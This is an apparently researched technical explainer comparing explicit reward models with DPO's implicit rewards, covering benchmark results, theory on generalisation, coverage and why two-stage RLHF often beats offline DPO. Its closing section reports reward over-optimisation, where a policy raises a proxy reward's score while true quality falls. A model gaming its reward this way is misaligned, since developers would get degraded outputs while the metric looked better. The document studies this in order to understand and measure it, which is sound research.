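Two further tests with Gemma-2B each changed one thing. In the first, the reward models were trained on summaries of Reddit posts and then ranked summaries of news articles. In the second, the prompts still came from UltraFeedback, but Llama-3-8B models wrote new responses and GPT-4 labelled them. The explicit model ranked the responses better in both tests.

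Lin and colleagues also tested whether the difference affected policy training. They started from a Gemma-2B model trained with DPO and followed a procedure like DICE's, using one reward or the other to pick the best and worst of the policy's eight responses to each prompt. The starting policy had a length-corrected win rate of 10.09% against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval. After two rounds, the win rate rose to 13.86% with the explicit model's labels but only to 11.13% with the implicit reward's.

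Lin and colleagues used the log-ratio without DICE's length penalty, so part of the shortfall may come from a length bias that developers can remove.

### Benchmarks of released models

Benchmarks cover many more models, but those models differ in many ways besides the kind of reward. *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) scored more than 80 models on pairs of responses about chat, safety and reasoning. Tülu 2, a 70-billion-parameter model trained with DPO, scored 76.1, while ArmoRM, an explicit reward model with 8 billion parameters, scored 89.0.

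DPO models did especially badly on the test sets of older preference datasets, such as Anthropic's dialogues and the Reddit summaries. Three sizes of Tülu 2 scored between 47.7% and 52.8%, about the same as guessing, while the leading explicit models scored between 71% and 75%. Some explicit models had trained on data from the same sources, but the Starling models had not, and the larger one still scored 71.4%. DPO models' scores also varied widely between tasks. Qwen1.5-7B-Chat, for example, scored 90.4% on reasoning but only 53.6% on ordinary chat.

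The benchmark *RMGAP* (May 2026) shows a similar gap between newer models. The log-ratio of an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model trained with DPO ranked 55.4% of pairs correctly, compared with 70.0% for an explicit Skywork reward model of the same size. In picking the best of several responses, the log-ratio scored 31.1% and the Skywork model 49.2%. Again, the models had different training data, so the kind of reward may explain only part of the gap.

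*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) found the opposite ranking among Tülu 2.5 models trained on the same preference data. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Scorer | Anthropic dialogues | StackExchange | Nectar | Chatbot Arena |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO model, with the reference | 62.1 | 59.9 | 58.8 | 57.5 |
| Explicit reward model | 60.1 | 56.9 | 54.1 | 52.2 |
| DPO model, without the reference | 54.4 | 53.6 | 44.6 | 47.8 |

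The implicit reward ranked unseen responses better than the explicit reward in all four cases, by between 2.0 and 5.3 points. It did worse in all four when the researchers left out the reference model and scored responses by the policy's log-probability alone.

Unlike most preference datasets, RM-Bench consists mostly of pairs in which GPT-4o wrote both responses and the wrong one contains a subtle error. In one example, the correct response says that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition, and the wrong one is identical except that "entanglement" replaces "superposition". An explicit reward model gave the correct response 4.48, the wrong one 4.47, and a longer version of the wrong one 4.66.

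The benchmark includes three versions of each response (short, detailed, and detailed with formatting) to measure how much style affects a reward. Skywork's explicit model ranked 89.0% of pairs correctly when the better response also had the more elaborate style, but only 46.6% when the worse one did. The implicit reward of the 13-billion-parameter Tülu 2 had the same weakness, scoring 86.9% and 37.7%. The implicit reward's advantage on matched data therefore doesn't mean that style has no effect on it.

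### What each reward learns from one pair

The two kinds of reward can share the same starting model, data and loss, so it isn't obvious why their accuracy should differ. To find the cause, Noam Razin and colleagues, in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, worked out how a single training step on one pair changes the reward of another response y′ to a prompt x′. To simplify the mathematics, they assumed that training changes only the network's last layer and leaves the hidden states fixed.

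Let h(x, y) be the hidden state at the end of response y. An explicit reward model computes u · h(x, y), where the vector u holds the weights of the linear layer. A training step on a pair adds a multiple of h(x, y_w) − h(x, y_l) to u, so the reward of the other response changes by

Δr(x′, y′) = ηg h(x′, y′) · (h(x, y_w) − h(x, y_l))

Here η is the learning rate, and g = σ(r(x, y_l) − r(x, y_w)) is the pair's weight in the loss. The reward of y′ rises if its hidden state is more closely aligned with the winner's than with the loser's. The wording of y′ affects this change only through its hidden state. Because hidden states tend to encode meaning, the reward should also rise for a response that makes the winner's point in different words.

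In a language model, the last layer holds a vector of weights for each token in the vocabulary, and the implicit reward depends on the probabilities that this layer produces. Let v be either response in the training pair, v_j its token at position j, and s_j the prompt and text before that token. Define y′_k and s′_k in the same way for the other response. For a small learning rate, the change in the implicit reward is approximately

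Δr̂(x′, y′) ≈ ηgβ² (C(y_w) − C(y_l)), where C(v) = Σ_k Σ_j ρ_kj h(s′_k) · h(s_j)

The hidden states still matter, but each comparison between them now has a coefficient that depends on the tokens:

ρ_kj = 1[y′_k = v_j] − π(y′_k | s_j) − π(v_j | s′_k) + Σ_a π(a | s′_k) π(a | s_j)

The first term is 1 if the two tokens are the same and 0 otherwise, and the last sum runs over the whole vocabulary. When the tokens match, ρ is positive and the step works much as it does in the explicit model. When they differ, ρ can be negative, most likely when each token would have been a plausible choice in the other's place, as synonyms often are. Raising the reward of one wording can then lower the reward of another with the same meaning, because the two share a fixed amount of probability.

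Suppose a prompt has four possible one-token answers, and a labeller prefers "yes" to "no". All four answers follow the same hidden state, so only the coefficients differ. The table omits factors shared by every row.

| Answer | Probability | Coefficient with "yes" | Coefficient with "no" | Net change in reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "yes" | 0.4 | 0.5 | −0.3 | 0.8 |
| "sure" | 0.3 | −0.4 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
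| "no" | 0.2 | −0.3 | 0.9 | −1.2 |
| "nope" | 0.1 | −0.2 | 0 | −0.2 |

The step lowers the implicit reward of "sure", even though "sure" means the same as "yes". It lowers the reward of "nope" by exactly the same amount, so it doesn't change how the implicit reward ranks the two. An explicit reward model trained on the same pair, "yes" and "no", would learn to rank "sure" above "nope" if the difference between their hidden states pointed in roughly the same direction as the difference between those of "yes" and "no".

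### The unseen-token theorem

The tie between "sure" and "nope" lasts however long training continues. Razin and colleagues prove this under two strong assumptions, that the hidden states stay fixed and that every training response is a single token. They also assume that each kind of reward can rank all the training pairs correctly and that the learning rate is small enough. Gradient descent then makes both rewards fit the training data perfectly, but on test pairs whose tokens never appeared as training responses, the implicit reward's accuracy is exactly 0.5 throughout training.

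When the loss compares two one-token answers to the same prompt, the normalising term in the softmax cancels, which leaves only the weight vectors of those two tokens. Training therefore never changes the weights of a token that never appears as a response. Two unseen tokens keep the difference in log-probability they had under the reference model, so their implicit rewards are equal.

The explicit reward can do better. Its weight vector u gradually turns towards the *max-margin separator*, the shortest vector that scores every training winner at least 1 point above the corresponding loser. After enough training, the explicit reward correctly ranks every test pair that this separator ranks correctly. The number of such pairs depends on the hidden states. If good and bad unseen answers don't differ in the same direction as the training answers did, the theorem doesn't guarantee that the explicit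 reward will rank them correctly.

The theorem's two main assumptions don't hold in a real DPO run, because training changes the hidden states and long responses share most of their vocabulary with the training data. We therefore can't use the theorem to predict how large the gap between the two rewards will be in practice.

### A test with paraphrases

Razin and colleagues next ran experiments in which training could change the whole network. In the simplest, each prompt asked whether the model agreed with a statement. The chosen responses were four handwritten expressions of agreement, such as "A truthful reply is yes", and the rejected ones were four of disagreement, such as "My judgement: no". The researchers trained both kinds of reward from four language models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, then tested them on new wordings such as "My response would be certainly" and "I lean toward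 nope".

Both rewards ranked the original responses perfectly on both old and new prompts. On the paraphrases, the explicit reward was still perfect, but the implicit reward was right only about 2% of the time, which is worse than the theorem's 50%. The implicit reward had therefore learned to rank disagreement higher in the new wording.

The wording probably made this result more extreme. Both new wordings for agreement begin with "My", as do two of the four rejected responses in the training data, but none of the chosen ones do. An implicit reward that had learned to penalise "My" at the start of a response would get these pairs wrong. It would still clearly be relying on a superficial cue, but two new wordings on each side are too few for the 2% to indicate how often paraphrasing would reverse a ranking in general.

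### Results on chat and mathematics

The larger experiments used six language models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. Razin and colleagues trained both types of reward model on 2,000 pairs from UltraFeedback and, separately, on 1,000 pairs from RewardMATH, a set of correct and incorrect solutions to math problems. They had GPT-4.1 paraphrase the UltraFeedback test responses and translate them into French and Spanish. The table shows percentage accuracy, averaged over the six models and three training runs of each.

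| Test pairs | Explicit, trained on chat | Implicit, trained on chat | Explicit, trained on mathematics | Implicit, trained on mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 75.2 | 64.6 | 48.7 | 47.5 |
| UltraFeedback, paraphrased | 68.7 | 57.9 | 46.7 | 43.3 |
| UltraFeedback, in French | 64.5 | 61.6 | 48.4 | 47.5 |
| UltraFeedback, in Spanish | 66.2 | 61.2 | 48.5 | 46.2 |
| RewardMATH | 59.4 | 59.3 | 97.1 | 97.2 |
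| RewardBench, mathematics | 51.3 | 73.7 | 98.8 | 51.5 |
| RewardBench, code | 75.4 | 83.0 | 60.4 | 74.0 |

For the rewards trained on chat, Razin and colleagues call the paraphrases and translations a *token-level shift*, because the tokens change but the meaning stays the same. The explicit reward averaged 66.5% on these and the implicit reward 60.2%. On mathematics and code, which they call a *domain shift*, the implicit reward scored higher, 72.0% to 62.1%.

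The paraphrase results support the theory less than the averages suggest. Rewording the responses lowered the explicit reward's accuracy by 6.5 points and the implicit reward's by 6.7, but if the implicit reward were unusually sensitive to wording, its accuracy should have fallen much more. Razin and colleagues argue that the ordinary test set is already close to a token-level shift, since its responses resemble the training data in meaning but use different words. That would explain why the implicit reward is already 10.6 points less accurate on the ordinary test set, but it would also mean that the paraphrases add little evidence.

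The rewards trained on mathematics fit the theory better. The explicit and implicit rewards both scored 97% on new RewardMATH pairs, so both had learned to rank that kind of solution. On RewardBench's mathematics pairs, which come from another source, the explicit reward scored 98.8%, while the implicit reward scored close to chance.

The implicit reward's win under domain shift comes entirely from the two RewardBench sets, since it tied with the explicit reward on RewardMATH. Each of RewardBench's mathematics pairs contains a human-written solution and a faulty one from a language model, so a reward could rank many of them by writing style without checking the mathematics. The implicit reward scored 73.7% on these pairs after training on chat but only 51.5% after training on mathematics, which suggests that the higher score does not reflect an ability to judge solutions.

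The code pairs are better evidence for the implicit reward. It ranked them better than the explicit reward did after both kinds of training, and the correct and faulty programs often differ by only one or two tokens, so style can't easily explain the result.

### Other explanations for the gap

Razin and colleagues reject a common explanation for the gap, which is that DPO has to learn to write good responses and this is harder than recognising them. Part of their evidence is an experiment in which they trained an implicit reward model to recognise valid routes through a graph almost perfectly, even though the same model never produced one.

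They also tested whether two differences in how the rewards use the network explain the gap. An explicit reward model usually reads only the final hidden state, whereas an implicit reward depends on the hidden states all along the response, which may be misleading when the meaning becomes clear only at the end. The gap remained when the researchers trained an explicit reward on the average of all the hidden states, and when they trained an implicit reward without a reference policy. (The second result doesn't contradict RM-Bench, where the models were trained with a reference policy that was removed only at scoring time.) Different learning rates and values of β led to the same pattern. Both kinds of reward ranked more than 99% of the training pairs correctly, so the gap didn't arise because the implicit rewards had learned less from their training data.

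A third kind of reward is the probability that a language model says "Yes" when given the prompt and response and asked whether the answer is correct. After training on chat, this reward scored 71.4% in distribution and 66.6% on the paraphrases and translations, much closer to the explicit reward than to the implicit one. After training on mathematics, it scored 91.8% on RewardBench's mathematics pairs, where the implicit reward scored 51.5%. Since a token probability can make a good score, the implicit reward's weakness seems to come from using the probabilities of the response's own tokens.

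This suggests that developers who still want one model to both write and score responses could train it to answer the "Yes" question as well. Including several wordings of each response in the preference data might also help, because fewer test tokens would be new. Razin and colleagues did not test whether either change improves the implicit reward. Lin and colleagues recommend the simpler approach of training a separate explicit reward model to label new pairs for DPO.

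### Reconciling the results

Lin and colleagues found that the explicit reward ranked responses better than the implicit reward out of distribution, whereas Razin and colleagues found that it ranked them worse on mathematics and code. The disagreement is partly over terms. Most of Lin and colleagues' out-of-distribution pairs came from other datasets of chat and summaries, which are closer to what Razin and colleagues call a token-level shift. Both studies found that the explicit reward does better under that kind of shift.

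However, Lin and colleagues also tested their Gemma-2B rewards on RewardBench's reasoning pairs, which cover the same mathematics and code. After training on UltraFeedback, the explicit reward scored 83.0% and the implicit reward 71.7%, the opposite of Razin and colleagues' result with the same training source. The explicit reward also scored higher after training on Anthropic's dialogues, 70.3% to 65.0%. After training on Chatbot Arena, the implicit reward scored higher, 73.6% to 62.0%.

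The amount of data may account for much of this. Lin and colleagues trained on roughly 100,000 UltraFeedback pairs for one or two passes, whereas Razin and colleagues trained on 2,000 pairs for five. More data would help the implicit reward in distribution, because fewer test tokens would be new. The two rewards were much closer in distribution in Lin and colleagues' experiments. More data might also give the explicit reward enough varied examples to judge mathematics and code. But the Chatbot Arena set also had far more than 2,000 pairs, and the implicit reward still ranked responses better. The two studies also used different language models and settings, and neither varied the amount of data on its own.

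The comparison in RM-Bench suggests that the kind of error also matters. The responses in its pairs, like those in the code pairs, are often similar except for a few tokens. An implicit reward scores each of those tokens directly, whereas an explicit model has to preserve the difference in its final hidden state. An implicit reward's sensitivity to exact wording could therefore help it catch a one-word mistake, but also make it underrate a good answer that uses unfamiliar words. None of these studies tested this explanation directly, but it fits the results better than the claim that one kind of reward always generalises better.

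### What accuracy leaves out

Accuracy doesn't measure how far apart two rewards are. Razin and colleagues therefore also measured the *reward margin*, the average absolute difference between the rewards of the two responses in a pair, divided by the standard deviation of all the rewards. The explicit reward had the larger margin in every test category. After training on chat, for example, its margin was 1.01 in distribution, versus 0.81 for the implicit reward. The margin matters for RL because a policy learns slowly if its responses all get nearly the same reward.

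A large margin is an advantage only if the ranking is right, but the measure doesn't account for which response scored higher. On RewardBench's mathematics pairs, the explicit reward trained on chat had a slightly larger margin than the implicit one (1.09 against 1.06), even though it ranked the pairs barely better than chance.

Accuracy also depends on whose responses a benchmark contains. DICE's implicit reward did well on the policy's own responses. This may matter more than accuracy on a broad benchmark to a developer who only wants to label the policy's next batch of responses.

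A reward model that ranks responses more accurately may not train a better policy. Liu and colleagues used PPO to train a policy against each of four explicit reward models, then compared the rewards' benchmark accuracy with the policies' results on mathematics, code and safety tasks. The correlation was 0.55 for RM-Bench and 0.21 for RewardBench, and with only four models, neither was statistically significant. A three-point advantage in ranking accuracy is therefore weak evidence about which reward would train the better policy.

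## Why two-stage training often gives a better policy

Benchmark accuracy is a poor guide to the policy a reward will produce, so researchers have also compared the policies directly. In most of these comparisons, methods with an explicit reward model beat offline DPO. This is surprising, because both approaches learn from the same preference pairs, and sampling new responses from a policy adds no human judgments. Fitting a reward model to the pairs can lose information about people's preferences but can't add any, according to the data processing inequality from information theory.

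### When the two methods must agree

Swamy and colleagues prove that, under idealised conditions, RLHF and DPO produce the same policy. A network's *class* is the set of all functions it can represent with any choice of weights. The theorems assume that the classes match, so that every reward the explicit model can represent is the implicit reward of some available policy, and every available policy's implicit reward is one the explicit model can represent. They also assume exact optimisation, meaning that each stage of training finds the best solution in its class. When there is a reference policy, they also assume *realisability*, meaning that the network can represent the policies that minimise the loss over all possible policies.

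Reward-model training and DPO minimise the same Bradley-Terry loss over the same set of rewards, so they yield the same reward. RLHF then looks for the policy that maximises the KL-regularised objective for this reward. The reward is the log-ratio of the DPO policy, and every policy is optimal for its own log-ratio, so RL produces the same policy as DPO.

The result holds for any number of preference pairs and any choice of responses in them, so a small or biased dataset harms both methods equally. If RLHF gives a better policy in practice, at least one of the result's assumptions must be false.

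### When a class is too small

In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Song and colleagues (2026) assume exact optimisation and unlimited data but allow the reward and policy classes to be too small. They score each policy by the KL-regularised objective under the true reward. How two-stage training compares with direct policy training then depends on whether the reward class contains the true reward and whether the policy class contains the optimal policy.

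| | Reward class adequate | Reward class too small |
|---|---|---|
| Policy class adequate | Both methods are optimal | DPO is optimal; RLHF is at best equal |
| Policy class too small | RLHF finds the best available policy; DPO is at best equal | Either can win; they tie if the classes match |

Their counterexamples use three responses. Suppose A and B have a reward of 1, C has a reward of 0, the reference policy gives each a probability of one third, and β is 0.1. Suppose also that the policy network can only represent policies in which C's log-ratio is halfway between those of A and B. Then no available policy can make both A and B more likely than C.

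RLHF learns the true rewards and does as well as this limit allows by putting nearly all the probability on A, or on B. The objective is then about 1 − 0.1 × log 3 ≈ 0.89. DPO fits the pairwise preferences instead. Shifting probability towards A improves the fit on A against C, but worsens it on B against C and on A against B. The best fit makes all three responses equally likely, which gives an objective of only 0.67.

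If the explicit reward model has this limit and the policy doesn't, the result reverses. The reward model gives all three responses the same score, so RL leaves the policy at the reference, which scores 0.67. DPO divides almost all the probability between A and B and scores 0.96.

Shi and colleagues also study online DPO, which in their analysis gets true preference labels for new responses during training. When only the policy class is too small, online DPO can still do no better than offline DPO, as in one of their examples. When the policy and reward classes are both too small but match, RLHF and offline DPO perform equally well, and online DPO can beat both.

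They expect the policy class to be the more common problem. An explicit reward model only has to score the finished response, whereas the policy's log-ratio for each token also includes the value of everything that might follow. The policy therefore has a harder function to represent than a reward model of the same size.

The experiments created the different cases by restricting parts of GPT-2-large, which has 774 million parameters. With the first half of the policy's layers frozen and the true reward given to RL, RLHF beat online DPO. With only the reward model's last block and linear layer trained, online DPO won, whether or not the policy was also restricted. These results show that either the policy or the reward model can be the bottleneck, but not which one it is in a much larger model.

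### A sparse reward that DPO makes dense

With limited data, DPO can do worse than two-stage training even if both classes are adequate. Shi and colleagues prove this for responses of two tokens, each described by d numerical features. The reward is a weighted sum of features, and only k of the first token's d features affect it. Explicit reward learning can exploit this sparsity by favoring solutions with few non-zero weights. DPO's log-ratio for the first token also includes the value of the second tokens likely to follow. That value can depend on every feature, so the weights DPO has to learn are no longer sparse.

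The proof measures the average squared error in the reward difference between the two responses in each training pair. With n pairs, DPO's error is of order d/n, while reward learning can reduce the error to about (k log d)/n. The table gives both errors for 1,000 features and a million pairs, ignoring constant factors.

| Features that matter (k) | DPO, d/n | Reward learning, k log d / n | Ratio |
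|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0010 | 0.00007 | 14 |
| 42 | 0.0010 | 0.00029 | 3.4 |
| 75 | 0.0010 | 0.00052 | 1.9 |
| 145 | 0.0010 | 0.00100 | 1.0 |

Shi and colleagues cite an estimate that an effective reward model can use as few as 4.2% to 7.5% of its features, which corresponds to the middle two rows. In that range, explicit learning would reduce the error by a factor of 2 to 3.5, much less than in the first row.

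Even this advantage depends on an impractical learning method. Reaching an error of k log d / n requires limiting the number of non-zero weights in the reward model, which generally means searching through sets of features. There are about 10^23 ways to choose 10 features from 1,000. A practical alternative penalises the total size of the weights, but it only guarantees an error of at most √(k log d / n). For k = 10 that is 0.0083, eight times DPO's error. The proof that DPO can't do better than d/n also requires n to be at least of order d², and with that much data the practical method's guarantee is always weaker than d/n.

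The theorem therefore shows that DPO can destroy useful structure in a reward, but not that ordinary reward-model training would use that structure. Shi and colleagues' experiments lend some support to the practical claim. They trained GPT-2-large on 1,000 to 9,000 preference pairs, and explicit rewards did better than DPO's implicit rewards as the number of pairs fell.

### Offline and online DPO with the same preference data

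Comparisons of DPO with PPO change the optimiser as well as the reward. Swamy and colleagues avoided this by using the DPO loss for both offline and online training. They started from Pythia models fine-tuned on human-written summaries of Reddit posts, and trained both an offline DPO policy and an explicit reward model on the same human preference pairs. For online DPO, a policy wrote 25 summaries of each post, the reward model ranked them, and the best and worst became a new training pair. Humans did not label these pairs, unlike in Shi and colleagues' analysis. The policy wrote all its summaries before this round of training, and the training settings stayed the same.

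In GPT-4o evaluations, online DPO produced better summaries than offline DPO. When both methods started from the same fine-tuned model, online DPO's win rate was 10 to 12 points higher, and the gap stayed about the same when the researchers used smaller fractions of the preference data. A round of online DPO also improved the policy that offline DPO had already trained. The online policy scored better on the regularised likelihood of the data too, so the gain was not limited to GPT-4o's ratings.

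An explicit reward model can thus improve a policy even when all the policy training uses DPO. Swamy and colleagues examined six possible reasons for this, including several that other researchers had proposed.

### Learning from the policy's own samples

Labels may be more useful on responses that the policy is likely to write. In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) favour this explanation. They used an 11-billion-parameter preference model instead of people to label four datasets of summaries and dialogue. They then trained 770-million-parameter policies with the IPO loss, either on the labelled pairs or on the policies' own samples. To judge those samples, they used a smaller preference model fitted to the same labelled pairs.

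Online training generally gave a higher win rate than offline training at the same KL divergence from the starting policy. The best online policies also beat the best offline ones on all four datasets, though the difference was small on two.

Tang and colleagues then saved every pair from the online runs, shuffled them and trained new policies on them offline. These policies saw the same responses and labels as the online ones, but not at the stage of training when they would have written similar responses themselves. On most datasets they did little better than ordinary offline policies, but on Chat Arena they came close to the online result. Shuffling the pairs only slightly did not hurt performance.

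Better responses didn't close the gap between offline and online training either. When Tang and colleagues used pairs written by the final online policy, offline training ended only slightly above its starting point. Offline training worked better when at least one response in each pair came from the starting policy. The gap narrowed only slowly as policies grew, up to 11 billion parameters.

With a simpler loss that only raises the probability of the winning response, training on shuffled online data worked about as well as online training. The order of the data may therefore matter most for losses that compare two responses.

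Swamy and colleagues object that new samples contain no new information about people's preferences, because a reward model trained on the old pairs labels them. To test whether redundant examples might still make a good policy easier to find, they added prompts, which nearly tripled the online training data but hardly changed the win rate.

The argument about information doesn't rule out that on-policy samples help, as the shuffled data show. Training is a search, and its result can depend on when each example is used.

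One of Swamy and colleagues' tests suggests that the source of the samples also matters. The original human preference pairs came from many different policies. To test whether reward models benefit more than policies from this variety, the researchers replaced the pairs with ones written by the fine-tuned starting model and labelled by GPT-4o. Online DPO still improved the offline DPO policy, so variety can't explain the whole advantage. However, online and offline DPO now did about equally well when both started from the fine-tuned model, so the explicit reward model gave no clear benefit until it could label samples from an improved policy.

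### Responses that the data don't cover

Offline pairs also leave most possible responses unlabelled. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the danger with an example of three responses. The reference policy gives the first two a probability of 0.5 each and never produces the third. The only preference pair favours the first over the second.

Suppose the preference data only shows that the first of three responses is preferred to the second, and the reference policy gives the third a probability of zero. The DPO loss reaches its minimum whenever the second response has a probability of zero, so a policy that gives the first response 0.1 and the third 0.9 fits the data perfectly. RLHF can't produce this policy, because its optimum multiplies the reference's probabilities, which keeps the third response at zero. The theorem that DPO and RLHF are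 equivalent doesn't apply here, since the third response would need an infinite reward.

This example relies on a unanimous preference, which pushes DPO to an extreme. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy et al., 2024) shows that DPO can fail even when preferences are uncertain and the implicit reward is almost right. With the same reference and β = 1, if the first two responses are equally good, the optimal policy is the reference itself. If the implicit reward is 0.1 too low for both responses, each gets a probability of 0.5 × e^(−0.1) ≈ 0.45. The remaining 0.095 must go to the third response, which has zero probability under the reference, so the KL divergence from the reference is infinite. The same error in an explicit reward would do no harm, because lowering both scores by 0.1 leaves the optimal policy unchanged.

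Song and colleagues express the general result in terms of *coverage*. Let C be the largest factor by which any policy could raise a response's probability above the reference policy's. If the implicit reward has a mean squared error of ε on the reference policy's responses, DPO falls short of the optimal objective value by at most order C√ε. If C is infinite, DPO has no guarantee.

RLHF needs less coverage. If the explicit reward model's scores lie between −R and R, the KL divergence of the RLHF policy from the reference can't exceed 2R/β. The relevant factor is then the largest among policies within that distance. RLHF needs this limit on the scores, because it would also fail if the reward model gave the third response an infinite score.

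A language model gives every response a nonzero probability, so C is finite in practice, but it is enormous. The earlier 100-token example has roughly 10^470 possible responses, so at least one must have a probability of 10^−470 or less, which makes C at least 10^470. The factor for RLHF can also be very large, but it is never larger than C.

Song and colleagues tested the explanation by adding a KL penalty to DPO, computed on new, unlabelled samples from the policy. This method, HyPO, needs no reward model. It improved the results of two Pythia models on Reddit summaries.

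| Model | DPO win rate (%) | HyPO win rate (%) | DPO KL divergence | HyPO KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | 42.2 | 46.4 | 44.9 | 27.1 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 44.4 | 50.5 | 69.0 | 49.0 |

Some of the benefit of online training is therefore available without an explicit reward. HyPO's win rates were still lower than those PPO achieved in a comparable earlier experiment, so better control of the KL divergence probably isn't the whole explanation.

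Swamy and colleagues make the same point about HyPO, and add that SimPO performs well with no reference policy. They also argue that their offline and online runs used the same regulariser. This last argument is weaker, because the DPO loss restrains a policy only on the responses in its training pairs. When the policy generates those pairs itself, the same loss restrains it on responses it is likely to produce.

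Xu and colleagues found the expected problem in a small simulation with eight prompts and eight responses. DPO raised the probability of one uncovered response from 0.11 to 0.23. The explicit reward model also overrated some uncovered responses, but PPO's KL penalty limited the effect on the policy.

They also tuned PPO carefully, using large batches, normalised advantages and a slowly updated reference model. PPO then beat DPO in all their dialogue and coding tests. On CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, their 34-billion-parameter PPO model solved 22.4%, compared with 16.4% for the earlier 41-billion-parameter AlphaCode system. However, not all of these results involve learned rewards. Shi and colleagues cite the comparisons on one safety dataset and one coding benchmark as cases where RL had a perfect reward signal.

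### The generation-verification gap

Perhaps online training works better because explicit reward models score new responses more accurately than implicit ones. Swamy and colleagues compared an explicit reward model, DPO's implicit reward and an implicit reward trained without a reference policy. On held-out pairs from the training distribution, the explicit reward model was the most accurate and DPO's implicit reward was the least accurate.

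In a *best-of-N* comparison, each reward was then used to choose one of N summaries written by either the fine-tuned model or the offline DPO policy. As N grew, ranking the three rewards by the win rates of their chosen summaries gave the same order as ranking them by accuracy on held-out pairs. The explicit reward may therefore do well on new responses because it fits familiar ones better. But this doesn't explain why it fits them better, since all three rewards came from the same starting model and data.

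Swamy and colleagues favour the explanation that many tasks have a *generation-verification gap*, meaning that judging an answer is simpler than producing one. For example, a reward model only has to check that a route through a maze reaches the exit without crossing a wall, while a policy has to choose the right turn at every junction.

Swamy and colleagues also assume that neural networks need fewer examples to learn simple functions, even when the networks are large enough to represent complicated ones. Reward-model training would then find a simple reward, and RL would find a policy that is optimal for it. RLHF would in effect search only among policies that are optimal for simple rewards, whereas DPO searches among all policies. They prove that, under realisability assumptions, restricting a direct search to the smaller set would give the same policy as RLHF. They know of no convenient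 way to impose that restriction except to learn the reward first.

*Empirical Studies on the Limitations of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) supports part of this account. It reports that producing good answers is generally harder than distinguishing them from bad ones, and that a model needs more capacity to fit the DPO objective.

Swamy and colleagues found some evidence that summaries are easier to judge than to write. A reward model much smaller than the policy chose summaries about as well as one of the same size, and a much larger one did no better. They then tried to remove the gap in two ways:

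- They limited summaries to two words, which makes writing one almost as simple as judging one. Online DPO improved on offline DPO by only about one point, if at all.
- They replaced the preference labels with ROUGE-L, a score for how closely a summary's wording follows a particular human-written one. A judge that knew the human summary could simply copy it, so judging is no simpler than writing. Online DPO gave no improvement, although another pass of offline DPO raised the score slightly.

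Both results match the prediction, but neither isolates the effect of the gap. There are far fewer two-word summaries than full ones, so a fixed dataset covers them better. In the ROUGE-L test, the reward model had to estimate the overlap with a summary it wasn't shown, so inaccurate labels could explain the lack of improvement.

The theory also doesn't explain why online DPO lost its first-round advantage when the offline pairs came from the starting model, since summaries were still as hard to write and as easy to judge as before. Tang and colleagues' results with shuffled data are similarly hard to explain. A learned preference model had labelled all of those pairs, yet offline training on them usually fell short of online training. A simple judge may help, but which samples it judges, and when, also seem to matter.

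### Ranking without generating

Swamy and colleagues also use the gap to explain why implicit rewards ranked held-out pairs less accurately. Razin and colleagues reject this explanation in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, based on a proof and their experiment on routes through a graph.

Suppose a policy's implicit reward must be at least δ higher for every correct response than for every incorrect one. Multiplying the reference policy's probability of each correct response by e^(δ/β), then rescaling all the probabilities to sum to 1, is enough. The chance of producing a correct response rises by at most that factor. If the reference policy is right once in a billion attempts and δ = β = 1, the new policy is right only about 2.7 times in a billion, even though its implicit reward ranks every correct response above every incorrect one.

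The routes in the experiment were Hamiltonian cycles, which visit every point of a graph once and return to the start. Checking a route is easy, but computer scientists widely believe that finding a valid one is hard in general. The researchers trained Pythia-1B on pairs of one valid and one invalid route. On new graphs, the implicit reward ranked 99.3% of pairs correctly, compared with 98.0% for an explicit reward model. The model that supplied the implicit reward generated no valid cycles, even for the graphs it had trained on.

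This refutes the claim that an implicit reward must rank answers poorly whenever its model can't generate good ones. Razin and colleagues attribute the usual difference in accuracy to token-level cues. Shi and colleagues' narrower claim that an implicit reward can need more data could still be true, because the proof covers what a log-ratio can represent, not how many examples it takes to learn one.

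The result also leaves open whether the gap explains the difference in policy quality. The model could judge Hamiltonian cycles accurately but could not find them, and developers who use DPO usually want a policy that generates good responses. Tang and colleagues found the opposite pattern in their online policies, which wrote better responses than the offline policies even though their implicit rewards ranked less than half of the original preference pairs correctly, compared with 60% to 70% for the offline policies. RLHF could therefore produce better policies even if implicit rewards ranked responses well.

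Razin and colleagues didn't train a policy against either reward, so the Hamiltonian experiment doesn't show that RLHF would have found the cycles. If the explicit reward separated valid from invalid routes by the same δ, the optimal policy at the same β would also raise the chance of a valid route by at most a factor of e^(δ/β). A developer could lower β in the second stage without retraining the reward model, but RL still couldn't learn from valid routes that the policy never sampled. The evidence that a generation-verification gap gives RLHF better policies comes mainly from the summarisation tests, where on-policy samples and better coverage could also have contributed.

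## What happens when each reward is optimised hard

DPO policies also get worse when training pushes them too far, even though they have no separate reward model whose mistakes they could exploit. The same happens to students that learn from a teacher's log-ratio. The causes differ between these cases, as do the measurements that detect the damage in time.

### Over-optimisation of explicit reward models

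Studying over-optimisation takes far more human judgments than researchers can afford to collect, so *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used a model in place of human judges. This 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project supplied the "gold" score and labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. The researchers fitted smaller proxy reward models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to these labels and optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy. As the policy moved away from its starting point, the gold score rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

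For RL, the gold score closely followed the formula

R(d) = d(a − b log d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and a and b are constants for a given proxy. The peak comes where log d = a/b − 1. If a = 0.9 and b = 0.3, for example, the gold score has risen by 2.2 at its peak, where the divergence is about 55. By a divergence of about 400, the whole gain has disappeared.

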